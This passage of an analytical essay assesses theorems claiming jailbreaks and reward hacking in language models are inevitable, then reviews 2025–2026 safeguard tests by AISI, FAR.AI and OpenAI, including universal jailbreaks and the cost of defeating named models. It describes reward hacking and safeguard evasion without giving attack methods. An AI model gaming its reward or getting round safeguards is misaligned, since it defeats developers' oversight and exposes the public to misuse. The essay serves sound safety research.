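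Su and colleagues expect harmful answers to outnumber safe ones, because people can phrase harmful information in many ways and developers can write only a limited number of safe replies. But a model can also phrase a refusal in many ways, and the number of possible phrasings does not determine how likely the model is to use them.

### Whether training lands in the safe region

The theorem treats the outcome of training as random and considers one harmful request. With probability at least

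1 − γₛ·(1 − Φ(a_ε)),

training produces a model that gives in to either the original request or a reworded one. Here Φ(a_ε) approximates the volume of the expanded harmful zone. The factor γₛ is the highest density of training outcomes in the remaining, safe region, with an even spread over the simplex counting as 1. It plays the same role as V in the sphere theorem.

In the example with 11 answers, the safe region holds 8.6% of the simplex. If training always ended somewhere in that region, with every point equally likely, γₛ would be 1/0.086, or about 11.6. Using the exact volume, the guarantee would then be 1 − 11.6 × 0.086 = 0. The same cancellation occurs however small the safe region is. The theorem therefore shows that few outcomes are safe if they are spread over the simplex, but not that training misses the safe region. Safety training exists to prevent such a spread. The arguments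 that safe policies are too rare to find have the same gap.

### Where an attacker can move the output

A more serious difficulty is that the attacker cannot directly choose a point on the simplex. In the image theorems, every point within ε of a photograph is another image that the attacker could submit. On the simplex, the points are outputs, but the attacker controls only the wording of the request, and which outputs a new wording can produce depends on the model. If a model responded to every wording of a harmful request with the same refusal probabilities, rewording the request would not help the attacker.

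Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can find wordings that move the output by up to ε towards the harmful zone, but the theorem was meant to establish whether such wordings exist. The assumption is especially strong when p is very small, as they say it should be. If p is 1%, an attacker with ε = 0.02 can raise the total probability of harmful answers by one percentage point, which is enough to enter the harmful zone from anywhere on the simplex. The proof then needs no geometry, because the volume calculation matters only for attackers who can shift less than p of the probability.

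The theorem also doesn't establish how much work finding these wordings would take. A filter outside the model that caught 99% of harmful answers, whatever the wording of the prompt, and replaced them with refusals would keep the total probability of harmful answers at or below 1%. With p = 0.1, the system would then never enter the harmful zone. An attacker might still look for wordings whose answers the filter misses, but for the theorem to apply, its assumption about the attacker would have to hold for the model and filter together.

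The paper has firmer support for the premise that harmful answers remain possible after training. Su and colleagues prove that a model which closely imitates its training data will also imitate the harmful part, if that part is not too small. Their limit on the error for harmful requests is the limit on the average error divided by the share of harmful requests. They cite an estimate that 0.2% of Llama 2's training documents are harmful, though they consider this much too low. At that share, the limit for harmful requests is 500 times the limit on the average error, which must therefore be below 0.2% for the theorem to be informative.

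The paper with "Impossible" in its title also proposes a change to safety training meant to enlarge the safe zone. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the change reduced the average attack success rate over 11 kinds of test from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. These gains are modest, but they show that safety can still be improved in practice.

### Reward hacking as a problem of coverage

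Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure used to train it by doing something its designers did not want. Nayebi (2026) argues in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that reward hacking is inevitable when a task has very many possible states and people can check only some of them.

The paper treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective gives every one of D possible states a value between 0 and 1. The agents succeed if, with high probability, their expected values for each objective differ by no more than ε. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

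M·N²·log(1/ε),

even if they reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that nobody can practically encode all human values and that developers should agree on a short list.

The claim about reward hacking relies mainly on another result, for agents that learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. For any protocol of a certain type, two agents' beliefs can differ by only a small amount ν in a way that requires a number of samples at least proportional to 1/ν. This is because random samples often miss rare states. If two distributions differ only in a state that comes up one time in a million, 100,000 samples will miss it about 90% of the time, and three million will miss it 5% of the time.

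This argument relies on coverage, not concentration of measure. It needs no distance between states, so it would work just as well for a list of unrelated events. According to the classifier theorems, almost every input is close to the bad set, whereas Nayebi concludes that random checks hardly ever find it.

To make the required sample size exponential in D, Nayebi chooses a ν of about e^(−D). With 100 states, that is about one in 10⁴³, far below the 1% each state would have if all were equally likely. Because values lie between 0 and 1, such a rare state hardly affects an average. Two agents with no private information who disagree only about that state already agree on the expected value to within any ordinary tolerance. They need the enormous sample only to detect the difference in their beliefs. Nayebi notes that the framework can also represent objectives that focus on rare events,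 for which the difference could matter.

A rare state is also more dangerous if something steers the system into it, as an attacker or training on a flawed reward might. The proposition models neither, so it proves that random sampling can miss a bad state, but not that a trained system will find and exploit it. The result is also a worst case over possible beliefs. A reward learned from examples can be accurate for unchecked states if they resemble the checked ones.

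The demand premise is also strict because the conclusion covers reward hacking anywhere in the state space. A safeguard could halt the system in unfamiliar situations without computing the correct action for each one, though this would make the system less useful.

### The positive results

Nayebi also proves that agreement is possible. Agents that reason perfectly reach it after a number of messages at most proportional to

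MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. They can start with different beliefs, and the bound stays the same if each message says only "high", "medium" or "low". Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages also reach agreement eventually, but the time may grow exponentially with D.

In one example, two agents with a single objective, a shared starting point and very loose tolerances might need a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. This figure is an upper limit for one protocol that makes the agents' conversation hard to distinguish from that of perfect reasoners, so a much faster method could exist.

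Nayebi advises concentrating checks on the situations where errors would do the most harm. This can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If a dangerous state comes up once in a million random samples but once in a hundred samples from a well-chosen group of situations, 300 samples from that group have a 95% chance of including it. The difficulty is knowing which situations to choose.

### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

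Published tests support the claim that jailbreaks exist, but also show that the effort needed to find one varies enormously. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks, which work for a range of harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards they tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

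The effort required rose sharply for some systems. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the safeguards of one and more than seven hours for the other. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues doesn't predict such a difference, because it concerns how many sentences a prompt needs, not how many hours it takes to find one that works. Success against every system doesn't confirm the theorem either, since each system may have had weaknesses that its developer could fix.

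Progress was uneven. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended categories, and AISI often found jailbreaks for other requests much more easily. Models with publicly available weights were especially hard to protect, because users can disable safeguards that run outside the model. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

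A July 2026 comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, points the same way. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. This test cannot prove that the first two models have no jailbreaks. But FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use, so at least part of the difference between models comes from developers' choices.

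Safeguards outside the model may explain part of the difference. OpenAI says it combines the model's own refusals with classifiers that monitor the system and later detection of misuse. On the company's tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests, yet its safeguards held in FAR.AI's comparison. The two tests used different requests and attacks, so this evidence is only suggestive. GPT-6 Astra, the next model, refused 91.5%. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that internal and external testing also found Astra more robust over longer interactions.

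A refusal rate of 91.5% alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. But repeated attempts also give a monitoring system more chances to detect the attack, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The theorems cover a single model and the inputs that could defeat it, and don't account for the possibility that the attacker loses access while searching.

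Safeguards that eventually fail can be useful. AISI expects dangerous capabilities to become cheaper to develop over time, which makes it very hard to protect every system that has them. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can still delay misuse while governments and others prepare. The demand premise fails for this purpose, because a safeguard only has to last long enough for those preparations to work.
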